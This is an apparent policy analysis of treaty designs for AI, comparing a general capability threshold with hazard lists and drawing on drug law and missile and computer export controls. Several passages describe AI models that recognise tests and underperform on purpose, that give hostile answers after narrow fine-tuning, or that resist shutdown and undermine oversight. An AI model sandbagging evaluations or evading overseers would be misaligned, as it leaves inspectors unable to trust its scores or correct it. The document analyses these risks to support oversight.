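One defence is to certify an exact file instead of a named model. Inspectors would record the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter, and any model with a different fingerprint would need a new test. This could work for a closed model if inspectors can check which file the company's servers are running. It can't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model from training it further.

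### What a low score would cost

AI companies sell general ability, so a company that made its model worse to get a lower score would lose customers. If it only made the model underperform on the official test, the low score would be hard to reconcile with the software the model was writing for customers. Anyone with a subscription could also run public benchmarks and compare the results with the official score.

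An entry for biological weapons is easier to game than a general scale. Almost nobody pays for help with these weapons, so a company loses little by removing or hiding that ability. The public would also struggle to detect that it was hidden, because the product may refuse the relevant questions anyway. An entry for cyberattacks is harder to game, because the same skills are valuable for programming and security work, and a model that seemed bad at them would be hard to sell.

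A general score is almost as easy to fake as a score for one hazard if the model has no customers. A state could keep a military model secret, and a company could use a model only for its own AI research. Neither would have to explain why a model with a low score sells well.

A company could also get around a general scale legally. If it wanted a model with dangerous biological abilities, it could build a narrow one that would score low on the scale without any cheating. As Nvidia did with the H800, it would give up what the rule measures and keep what it wants.

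Models that recognise tests are probably a bigger problem for a list of hazards than for a general capability scale. A request to plan an experiment with a dangerous virus is unusual and may look like a test, whereas a programming task looks like ordinary work. If a model can recognise hazard tests, inspectors should give little weight to its low scores on them, because it may have underperformed deliberately.

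### Secret tests, outside evaluators and repeat testing

Secret questions stop a developer from preparing a model for the exact questions in a test, but the model can still recognise the subject. The questions also become less secret with use, because a developer that runs its own model during a test can record every one. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts with one version of their model and 19.4% with three. To prevent this, inspectors would need to run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor, so the developer would have to trust the inspectors not to leak the model.

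Outside evaluators would do the most to prevent selective reporting, because they could choose the version, the settings and the tests. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A treaty body could adopt both rules. It could also count a model's highest score instead of its lowest, but in the earlier example the highest of ten results would be about three points too high. An average of several new tests on a version the evaluators choose would be fairer.

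Evaluators inside a company could also compare test results with how its staff use the model. If engineers rely on a model for difficult programming but it fails simple programming tests, something is wrong. Even so, abilities are harder to audit than computation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) estimates that thorough audits could measure how companies divide their computing power with an error of about 6%, even if the companies tried to cheat. Auditors of computing power can check a company's records against the number of chips it owns, but evaluators have no independent total to check a model's abilities against.

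Some cases will therefore remain uncertain. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they consider how to decide which computing work advances AI. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their activities, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that matters. A treaty that followed this principle would put a model in the stricter class when its classification was in doubt, until its developer provided better evidence. Developers would then gain nothing by making their tests inconclusive, though they could still gain by faking convincing results.

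Repeat testing removes the effect of luck, and unannounced tests can reveal an ability that a developer has restored. But a model that fails on purpose every time will produce consistent results, which may make a false score look more reliable. Repetition is much easier with a general index, which inspectors could recalculate within days of a change to the model. Laboratory trials with novices are too slow to repeat often, so inspectors checking for biological weapons risks would have to repeat written questions instead, which are the easiest to fail on purpose.

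## Which approach covers dangerous abilities no one has foreseen?

A list of hazards includes only abilities that someone has foreseen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Secret questions and repeat testing can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for. Supporters of a general scale consider this gap the best reason to prefer one. A model that can do something new and dangerous will probably also be better than its predecessors at many ordinary tasks, so its general score should be higher even if nobody has noticed the danger.

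A treaty that copied Anthropic's list of dangerous capabilities from September 2023 would have had no entry for automated AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. If the treaty had instead covered every model more capable than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, inspectors would have been visiting Anthropic well before that announcement, even if they had never considered automated research.

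A general capability scale covers an unforeseen hazard only if the hazard rises with general ability and the treaty's threshold lies below the point where the hazard begins.

### Does a new hazard rise with general ability?

Nobody can check whether either approach covers a hazard that is still unknown, but recent surprises offer some guidance. General ability is a mediocre predictor of how well a model can manipulate people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 models discussed politics with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion had a larger effect, and it made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

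Another surprise concerned a model's behaviour more than its ability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. A general scale would probably have put this model in the same class as the ordinary GPT-4o, and a list of hazards written in 2023 would not have covered this behaviour.

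A general scale is therefore most useful for hazards that come from broad skills such as planning and programming. It is much less useful for abilities that a developer can add with a little specialised training. The evidence on cyberattack and biology shows the same pattern.

### Is the threshold low enough?

Suppose inspections begin at a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a new hazard first appears in models that score 167. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, inspectors would have been visiting the leading developers for six months by then. If the hazard appears at 155 instead, the leading developers would have dangerous models for about four months before inspections began. Slower developers are a bigger problem, because they could go on releasing dangerous models that score between 155 and 160 for years without being inspected.

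Drafters can lower the threshold to be safer, but they cannot know when it is low enough. In September 2026, a threshold of 155 would have added Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to the models under inspection, along with others that may never turn out to have an unlisted hazard.

A hazard can also appear after a model has received its score. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better tools and prompts. A model's official score might stay at 158 while people learn to use the model for something no tester tried.

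Even if the threshold is low enough, inspectors can learn from a high general score only that a model deserves attention. They still have to find the danger, and companies have little experience of looking for dangers they haven't named. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve company frameworks score near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies to assess four named risks and to look for others.

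Duties to protect models against theft, release them gradually and report accidents promptly would limit the harm from a dangerous ability even if nobody had identified it. A general threshold can trigger these duties on its own, but developers can't use it to decide which requests a model should refuse.

### How company lists have changed

AI companies have kept lists of hazards since 2023, and their revisions show how well a list keeps up with new hazards. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives dates for four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The table shows when the companies added or removed four hazards.

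| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Added October 2024 | Part of "model autonomy" from December 2023; separate entry since April 2025 | On the first list, May 2024 |
| Manipulation | No entry in the current policy | On the first list, December 2023; dropped April 2025 | Added September 2025 |
| Undermining human oversight | Added in the 2026 rewrite | Under study since April 2025, with no threshold | Added February 2025; new entry April 2026 |
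| Surviving and spreading without human help | On the first list, 2023; no longer an automatic trigger from October 2024 | Part of "model autonomy"; under study since April 2025, with no threshold | "Autonomy" on the first list; no separate entry by April 2026 |

For five months in 2025, a treaty that copied any of the three companies' lists would have had no entry for manipulation. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but OpenAI dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the same update covered models that might interfere with people's attempts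 to turn them off.

OpenAI gave its reasons. It lists a hazard only if the hazard meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause the harm in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
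- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria for its list of hazards, and argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for regulators. That may be a sensible reason for a company to drop a hazard, but a treaty should not drop one on the same grounds, because treaties exist to deal with problems that no single company can solve. Negotiators who copy a company's list could leave out hazards that the company left to governments.

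The second criterion leaves a different gap because it excludes any ability that nobody can yet measure, however dangerous. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked hazards to its research topics in the same revision, partly because outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Tests can improve quickly, though. By March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) was testing manipulation in experiments that compared people who used no AI with people who talked to a model, which in some cases had been explicitly told to steer them. The experiments measured participants' behaviour and changes in their attitudes. The company's framework still lists manipulation as exploratory.

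In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the whole method because he thinks a developer who defends only against dangers it can describe in detail is bound to fail. But the history of these lists is weaker evidence for that view than it might seem, because none of the four hazards in the table was unforeseen. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and researchers were writing about AI that deceives its overseers long before any company had a framework. The companies knew about these dangers but disagreed about whether they were near, severe or measurable enough to list.

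One advantage of a general scale is that it covers some dangers nobody has imagined, as well as known ones that drafters leave off a list because they can't agree on them or test for them.

Companies have also rewritten entries on their hazard lists once models came close to meeting them. According to Bello, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that its new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading", but thought the model did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic changed the wording in May. The change may well have been right, but CeSIA, a French nonprofit, objects that a minimum safety standard is not binding if each company can change it.

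Anthropic's list includes automated AI research, which partly covers hazards the list doesn't name. The company included it because such research could make all the other listed threats "(and more)" develop very quickly. An inspector who watches for a sudden acceleration in research is therefore also watching for a likely source of new hazards. Watching for acceleration would not help with a hazard that appeared at the normal pace of progress.

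### Can general measures predict new abilities?

If general scores showed which abilities were coming, negotiators could add entries to the hazard list in time. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether scores can show this. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, collected examples of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better than chance.

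Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a mark only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the answers right. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90%, it will get 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, right. Giving a mark for each correct digit would have shown steady improvement.

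Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because tests give no partial marks, but many real harms are also all or nothing. An attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to cause a blackout causes no blackout, so the danger may appear suddenly even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. Partial marks would give inspectors early warning, but only for a task that somebody has already thought of and divided into steps. Scoring also doesn't explain all the sudden jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models stayed at chance on some tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring.

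Later evidence has not made individual abilities much easier to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts to predict larger models' test results from those of smaller ones. Results followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. In 2026 OpenAI linked its major mathematical results to a model with a loss of about 0.76, but only after the model had produced them. Within five ECI points, models went from never beating the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network to beating it every time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

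Models are also starting to exceed the range that the general measures cover reliably. Bello notes that in May METR estimated the time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, and warned that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. New abilities are most likely to appear in the most capable models, where these measures are least reliable.

A general threshold doesn't require anyone to predict the capability level at which a hazard will appear, though, as long as that level is above the threshold. The poor record of prediction is therefore a bigger problem for a list, because its drafters have to name a hazard before they can cover it.

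### Lessons from drug law

Drafters can try to broaden a list of hazards. Drug law offers several models for this, because chemists can evade a ban on a named drug by altering the molecule. One is to ban whole families of chemicals, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with nerve agents. The United States temporarily banned the family of substances related to fentanyl in 2018, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025.

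The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 goes beyond fixed families. It treats an unlisted substance as one of the most strictly controlled drugs if it is intended for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a listed drug. Most courts have required similarity in both chemical structure and actual, claimed or intended effect.

Sellers responded by labelling their products "not for human consumption". In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to a drug called AET, after chemists disagreed in court about whether its structure resembled that of two listed drugs. Other chemists avoided the structural test. The synthetic cannabinoids sold as "Spice" act on the same receptors in the brain as cannabis, but many have a very different structure.

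An analogue clause for AI would have to rely on effect alone, because inspectors can tell little about what a model can do from its structure. The clause could cover any ability that gives comparable help towards a listed harm, whatever the method. If the list named cyberattacks that black out a city, the clause would also cover a model that could cause the same blackout by manipulating automated electricity trading. This would close many small gaps, but it wouldn't cover a new kind of harm. Developers and inspectors would also argue about the word "comparable", much as the chemists argued about "similar".

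Britain took the opposite approach in its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the nervous system, except exempt ones such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. The Act is the closest drug law comes to a general scale, since a new drug is illegal to supply before anyone has named it. There were still disputes over which substances it covered. For example, the government's scientific advisers concluded that alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", fell outside the definition because they affect the brain only indirectly.

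### Emergency listing

American law also allows the government to list a drug temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The listing lasts two years while officials study the drug, and they can extend it by one year. The Drug Enforcement Administration announced in November 2010 that it intended to ban five synthetic cannabinoids, and the ban took effect in March 2011.

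A treaty body with a similar power could respond much faster than the Convention's members did to the Novichoks. At the recent pace, the best ECI score would rise by three or four points in three months, and by more than 30 in the 27 months that the Novichok amendment took.

But an emergency listing can't come before somebody recognises the danger, and testers may disagree about whether it exists. Bello writes that researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for self-replication, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. A treaty body would have to decide which result to rely on before making an emergency listing. The listing would also come too late for open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

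Under US export controls, officials can tell a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted product if there is a risk that a buyer will use it for weapons. In August 2022, they required Nvidia to get licences this way for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before the general rule on chips. A catch-all clause in an AI treaty could similarly let the inspectorate notify a developer that a particular model needs inspection. The inspectorate could act on an unexplained accident or a sudden jump in test scores, without waiting for negotiators to define a new hazard. A rival state might abuse this power, so the clause would need to require that each notice give reasons and an expiry date.

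### A ban based on purpose

The broadest catch-all clause would apply the Convention's general purpose criterion to AI by banning any use of a model for mass killing, even with a weapon nobody has invented yet. It would work best against a state or terrorist group that had decided to build such a weapon.

The clause would be much less useful for classifying a general model. A stock of chemicals usually has one owner with one purpose, whereas a general model may have millions of users, including doctors, students and perhaps a few people planning a murder. Its developer's purpose is to sell help with almost anything. The clause would treat that purpose as legitimate and prohibit only the use of the model for murder, which is already illegal nearly everywhere.

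The Convention relies mainly on quantity as evidence of purpose, but quantity is little help with an AI model, which is a file that anyone can copy. Inspectors could instead compare a developer's stated purpose with the data it bought, the tasks it rewarded in training and the tools it attached. If a company said it was building a customer-service model but had rewarded it for designing viruses that evade vaccines, the mismatch would be as suspicious as a tonne of nitrogen mustard in a hospital.

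Evidence from training records suits narrow models and specialised training. It fails when a dangerous ability is a by-product of ordinary training, as cyber ability increasingly is. In that case, the records would show only that a developer was teaching its model to program.

Some hazards can arise without any human intending them. Anthropic's entry for misaligned systems covers sabotage that a model is directed towards "either deliberately or inadvertently", and OpenAI's research category for self-replication includes a model that acts "at its own initiative". A ban on intentions would not apply if a model undermined its developer's controls without anyone intending it.

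Instead, a treaty would need to cover these cases by the harm a model could cause. Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe by deaths and economic damage, at about the same level as OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A clause could use that level as its threshold. If a developer found credible evidence that a model could help cause that much harm in a way no entry on the list covered, it would have to notify the inspectorate and delay release. Developers that never looked would have nothing to report, so the clause would also have to require a search for such evidence, at least by those with the most capable models.

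## Which approach is simpler to negotiate, verify and update?

A general capability scale needs less text than a list of hazards, since negotiators have to agree on only one number for each duty. Every catch-all clause or duty to search for new dangers gives governments more text to argue over. It is much less clear that the scale is easier to verify or update. Governments may agree on a short text quickly and then find that they can't check whether anyone obeys it, or that it covers the wrong models two years later.

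### A term that covers every AI system

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines "super intelligence" as all AI, which is about as simple as a rule can be. The order relies on an existing legal definition of AI. According to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), this covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Officials need no test to apply it, and it will seldom need updating, but it puts a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk, in the same class as GPT-6 Astra.

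Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability. Bello quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who describes it as "smarter than humans across the board". Two governments could therefore sign a ban on superintelligence while one thought it covered no existing model and the other thought it covered all of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition. The draft was due on 28 November, but none appears to be public yet.

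### Missiles: 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement, founded in 1987, in which 35 countries restrict their exports of missiles and drones. Members should almost never approve exports in its strictest category, which includes any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* explains that 500 kilograms was the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres was the shortest distance thought useful for a strategic strike.

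Even these two numbers need detailed definitions. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) takes about two pages to define "payload", with separate rules for ballistic missiles, space rockets, research rockets, cruise missiles and other drones. "Range" means the greatest distance the system could travel with full tanks, ignoring any limits the operator imposes. For rockets, it also assumes the best trajectory and no wind. An AI treaty would need similar rules for a model's score, such as testing the model with the best available tools and ignoring any limits on use that the developer could remove.

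A missile can also fly farther with a lighter payload. One advertised as carrying 400 kilograms for 350 kilometres might carry 500 kilograms for 300, so under the annex governments should consider how far it could fly with a different load. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook on the annex, warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications.

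The Missile Technology Control Regime's numerical thresholds became less useful when it took on more hazards. Since January 1993 it has also covered missiles that could carry chemical and biological weapons. These weapons can be much lighter than nuclear ones, so a 500-kilogram payload threshold excludes many missiles that could deliver them, and members have to judge what the buyer intends. The Arms Control Association calls this a more difficult and subjective task than denying a specific capability.

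They also restricted products that the United States, a leading member, wanted to sell. Large American drones such as the Reaper fell into the strictest category. The United States proposed looser rules for drones in March 2018, but members can change the annex only by consensus. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 it began to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 drones to Saudi Arabia.

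The regime has no penalties for this. Some critics want the United States to go further. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that supplying American missiles and drones to selected countries is now part of the solution to security problems. The two numbers have remained in place since 1987, but the United States no longer applies them in full to its own drones. A general AI threshold would face the same pressure if it covered a very profitable kind of model.

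### Computers: a limit that kept rising

American export controls on computers came closer to a general capability scale. They used composite theoretical performance, a single score in millions of theoretical operations per second that officials could calculate from a computer's specifications without running it. A computer's score was the same whether the buyer wanted to forecast the weather or design a warhead.

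In March 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* let companies export computers that scored up to 33,000 to a middle group of countries without individual licences. In October, the bureau raised the limit by 36%, to 45,000. Both times it cited the computer industry's continuing technological advances.

Chips were improving so fast that any fixed limit on computer performance soon covered common commercial machines. A computer that scored 40,000 was as useful for designing weapons in October as it had been in March, but it had become more common. In 1999 even Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the export limit for some countries, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. Buyers could also link many small computers, each below the limit, so the score of one machine became a worse guide to what its owner could do.

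The formula aged as well as the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, had agreed on in December 2005. The old score combined several kinds of operation. The new one counts only the high-precision arithmetic common in scientific simulations, and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers:

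adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

A computer that performed 2 trillion operations a second would score 1.8 if it used vector processors and 0.6 if it used ordinary ones. The limit in 2006 was 0.75, so only the vector machine would exceed it. This scoring method was better at picking out unusual computers, but chips kept improving, and the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the new limit too, after another Wassenaar agreement in December 2009.

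The missile numbers lasted longer than the computer limit, which depended on what the industry was selling, because they were based on a fact about the harm. The weight of a first-generation warhead does not change with the number of missiles on the market.

Governments could easily end up raising a general AI threshold, as they did with the computer limit. If the treaty body kept the scale stable, a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would represent the same ability in 2028 as today, but many more models would reach it. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table of September 2026 scored 157.3, and if its developer's best score rose by 14 points a year, it would pass 160 in about ten weeks. As inspections multiplied, governments would want a higher threshold, and the treaty body would struggle to explain why 160 in particular was dangerous.

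More models would cross the thresholds on a hazard list too, but supporters would have a better argument against raising those thresholds. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon is no less dangerous when fifty other models can do the same.

### What governments would give up

A general cap would restrict AI for software development, drug research, intelligence analysis and military planning, so every ministry and industry that wanted better AI would have a reason to oppose it. An entry for biological weapons on a list of hazards would have far fewer opponents.

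*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for this narrower kind of bargain. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, thinks the two countries should negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should move. Neither would benefit from AI that replicates by itself, evades oversight or enables catastrophic biological or cyber harm. They could agree in advance on warning signs and on which work to slow or pause when those signs appear. Wagman's signs include both specific ones, such as attempts to manipulate tests, and general ones, such as an unusual increase in computing power, so the proposal is not purely a list of hazards.

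A list also lets negotiators sign what they have agreed so far. Suppose it has five entries, and each has an independent 80% chance of being agreed before a summit. The chance that all five are agreed is 0.8⁵, or 33%, but on average four would be, and at least one almost certainly would. A general cap leaves no partial agreement to sign, because the two sides must agree on a single number.

The calculation makes the list look better than it is, because the entries that fail won't be random. A state with a strong cyber force might refuse an entry on cyberattack, or insist that it cover only help for criminals. The treaty could end up restricting only the abilities that neither government wanted. Under a general cap, a state would have to ask openly for a military exemption, so the gap would at least be visible.

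A cap also lets other countries catch up with the leader. If the United States is seven months ahead and both countries accept a cap at the level of the best American model, Chinese developers can keep going until they reach it, in about seven months. China might welcome that, but it might also suspect that American companies were continuing in secret. A hazard list would erase the American lead only in the listed abilities.

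The current American government would probably resist either approach. Wiley reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Other countries are more willing. According to Bello, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That phrase would fit either a general scale or a list, and Bello objects that states can't act together on a threshold until they have agreed on its definition.

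### What inspectors would need to see

Under either approach, inspectors first have to know that a model exists. Bello points out that companies may use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or never release them. Once inspectors have found a model, what they need depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | What inspectors need | What the owner might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | The model, with its best tools and enough computing power to run many tests | How far ahead or behind an unreleased model is |
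| Entry for biological weapons | A version that doesn't refuse, expert questions, and sometimes a laboratory with volunteers | A more dangerous version of the product, and perhaps which steps in making a weapon are hardest |
| Entry for cyberattack | A version that doesn't refuse, and a secure network with realistic targets | Methods of attack and unknown flaws in software |
| Entry for automated AI research | Records of the company's experiments, staff and pace of progress over several years | Its most valuable trade secrets |

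The general index is the easiest to check, because inspectors can send questions to the model without learning how it works. Automated research is the hardest to check, because the evidence is spread across the whole company. A list is therefore as hard to verify as its hardest entry, unless negotiators leave that entry out.

A state needs no permission to test open-weight models. In 2025, the American government's AI testing centre downloaded and tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

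National AI institutes have already tested models together. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists led a pilot for an international network of institutes, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on subjects including general knowledge and several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, even on these fairly ordinary tests. A later exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents and included cybersecurity. The American and British institutes also jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, including its biological and cyber abilities. These exercises show that governments can share hazard tests with close allies, but China was not a member of the network, and sharing tests with a rival is much harder.

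### Tests that rivals will not share

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for a list of hazards than for a general capability index. Mathematics and programming questions have to stay secret only until the test, because publishing them afterwards would not help anyone build a weapon. Good biology questions might have to stay secret for years.

Governments would also be reluctant to share their best cyber tests. The most convincing test is a well-defended system with a flaw that nobody else knows about, and intelligence agencies collect such flaws for their own use. An agency that put one into a joint test would lose it, because the other side could repair the flaw or exploit it. Each government would be tempted to withhold its best tests and bring weaker ones to the joint inspection. A model could then pass the treaty's test but fail the one that the rival government's experts trusted.

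Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Russia and the United States would not reveal the design of their warheads, so they worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The equipment never went into routine use, but an AI treaty could take the same approach with a sealed computer. One side would load its secret test, the other would load its model, and both would see only whether the model passed. Each side would have to trust that the computer had no hidden way to copy the test or the model.

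In a less ambitious method, each government would write its own secret test and run it on the same ten public models. If the two tests ranked those models in nearly the same order, each side would have some evidence that the other's test was honest. But this wouldn't prove much about secret models, because a government could include questions that its own developers had trained their models to fail.

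### What experts want from thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists many of these questions. The researchers, from GovAI, the OECD's AI programme and the University of Oxford, invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although not everyone answered every question. These are some of the average scores:

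| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Different capabilities should have different thresholds | 1.06 |
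| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |

The support for different thresholds favors a list to some extent. But the survey didn't ask about a single general capability scale, so it can't show that experts would prefer a list to such a scale. The low score for a single compute threshold doesn't show this either, because compute is an input to training, while a general capability scale measures the trained model's abilities. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking about capability thresholds may have suggested to respondents that such thresholds are desirable.

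The experts' first and sixth preferences in the table are hard to satisfy together, because each extra capability adds another test for outsiders to verify. Experts outside the private sector supported using compute to pick out models for closer examination (0.79), while those in the private sector were slightly against it (−0.17). A treaty would have to win over governments and companies with even more at stake than these experts. Of the experts who gave a location, 31% were in the United States, 16% in Britain and 14% in France. The published breakdown doesn't show how many, if any, were in China.

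### How fast treaties and AI change

Governments have revised technical rules at very different speeds. The last column shows how far the best ECI score would rise in the same time at 14 points a year:

| Change | Time | Rise in the best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| From the Wassenaar agreement on a new computer formula to the American rule | Just over 4 months | 5 points |
| From one American computer limit to the next, in 2000 | 7 months | 8 points |
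| From the Salisbury attack to new Novichok entries in force | 27 months | 32 points |
| From the American drone proposal to the first unilateral change | 28 months | 33 points |

Each of the two quicker changes needed only one government, either acting alone or carrying out what others had already agreed. The Novichok entries had to go through the Convention's amendment procedure, and the other members of the missile regime had not adopted the American proposal when the United States acted alone.

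Even a large group can act quickly on small technical matters. The MTCR (2023) marked a change to an item on test equipment in the November edition of its annex, and to an item on a kind of steel in the edition published four months later. An AI treaty could likewise leave its tests to a technical committee and reserve the thresholds for governments. This would suit a general index, which constantly needs harder benchmarks, as long as the committee could show that a new set of tests hadn't moved models across a threshold. The committee could also improve the tests for hazards already on a list. Adding a new hazard is harder to delegate, because it creates duties that no government has accepted.

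A general threshold could update automatically if it covered every model within ten points of the world's best, so nobody would have to renegotiate the number. But today's best model would drop out of the treaty in about nine months, although it would still be just as dangerous as it is now. Such a threshold might work for deciding which models to inspect when inspectors have limited time, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

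Negotiators also have to consider what happens if they can't agree on an update. Under a fixed general threshold, the treaty becomes stricter each year as ordinary models pass the line, and states that find this too burdensome may ignore the threshold or reinterpret it, as the United States did with drones. A list also becomes stricter for the hazards it names, but it doesn't cover new ones. A government that wants to keep a new ability unrestricted can do so by refusing to add it to the list.

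## Could a treaty use both?

A general capability threshold and a list of hazards weaken in different ways as AI improves, so a treaty that used both would still cover some dangerous models after one stopped working.

A treaty could combine a general scale with a hazard list in three main ways. With a gate, inspectors test a model for the listed hazards only if its general capability is above a threshold. With an either-or rule, the treaty covers a model if it is above the general threshold or meets any entry on the list. With a ceiling, the list governs most models, but the treaty forbids any model above a very high level of general capability, even if it passes every hazard test. Kaplan's set of measures, a general index plus two specific dangers, could fit any of these designs.

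### The European Union's gate

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these designs in force. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is a general capability scale with a moving threshold. The Act presumes that a model meets the threshold if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but doesn't specify a test of the capabilities themselves. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with less computation, based on evidence such as its benchmark results or its number of business users.

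Developers of models that pass this gate must assess and reduce the risks. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Developers must also look for unlisted risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

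A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has a similar structure. According to the legislative tracker Congress Docket, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It also lists kinds of "adverse AI incident", including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming by the AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the fine would be at least $1 million a day, and the bill's latest step was its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025.

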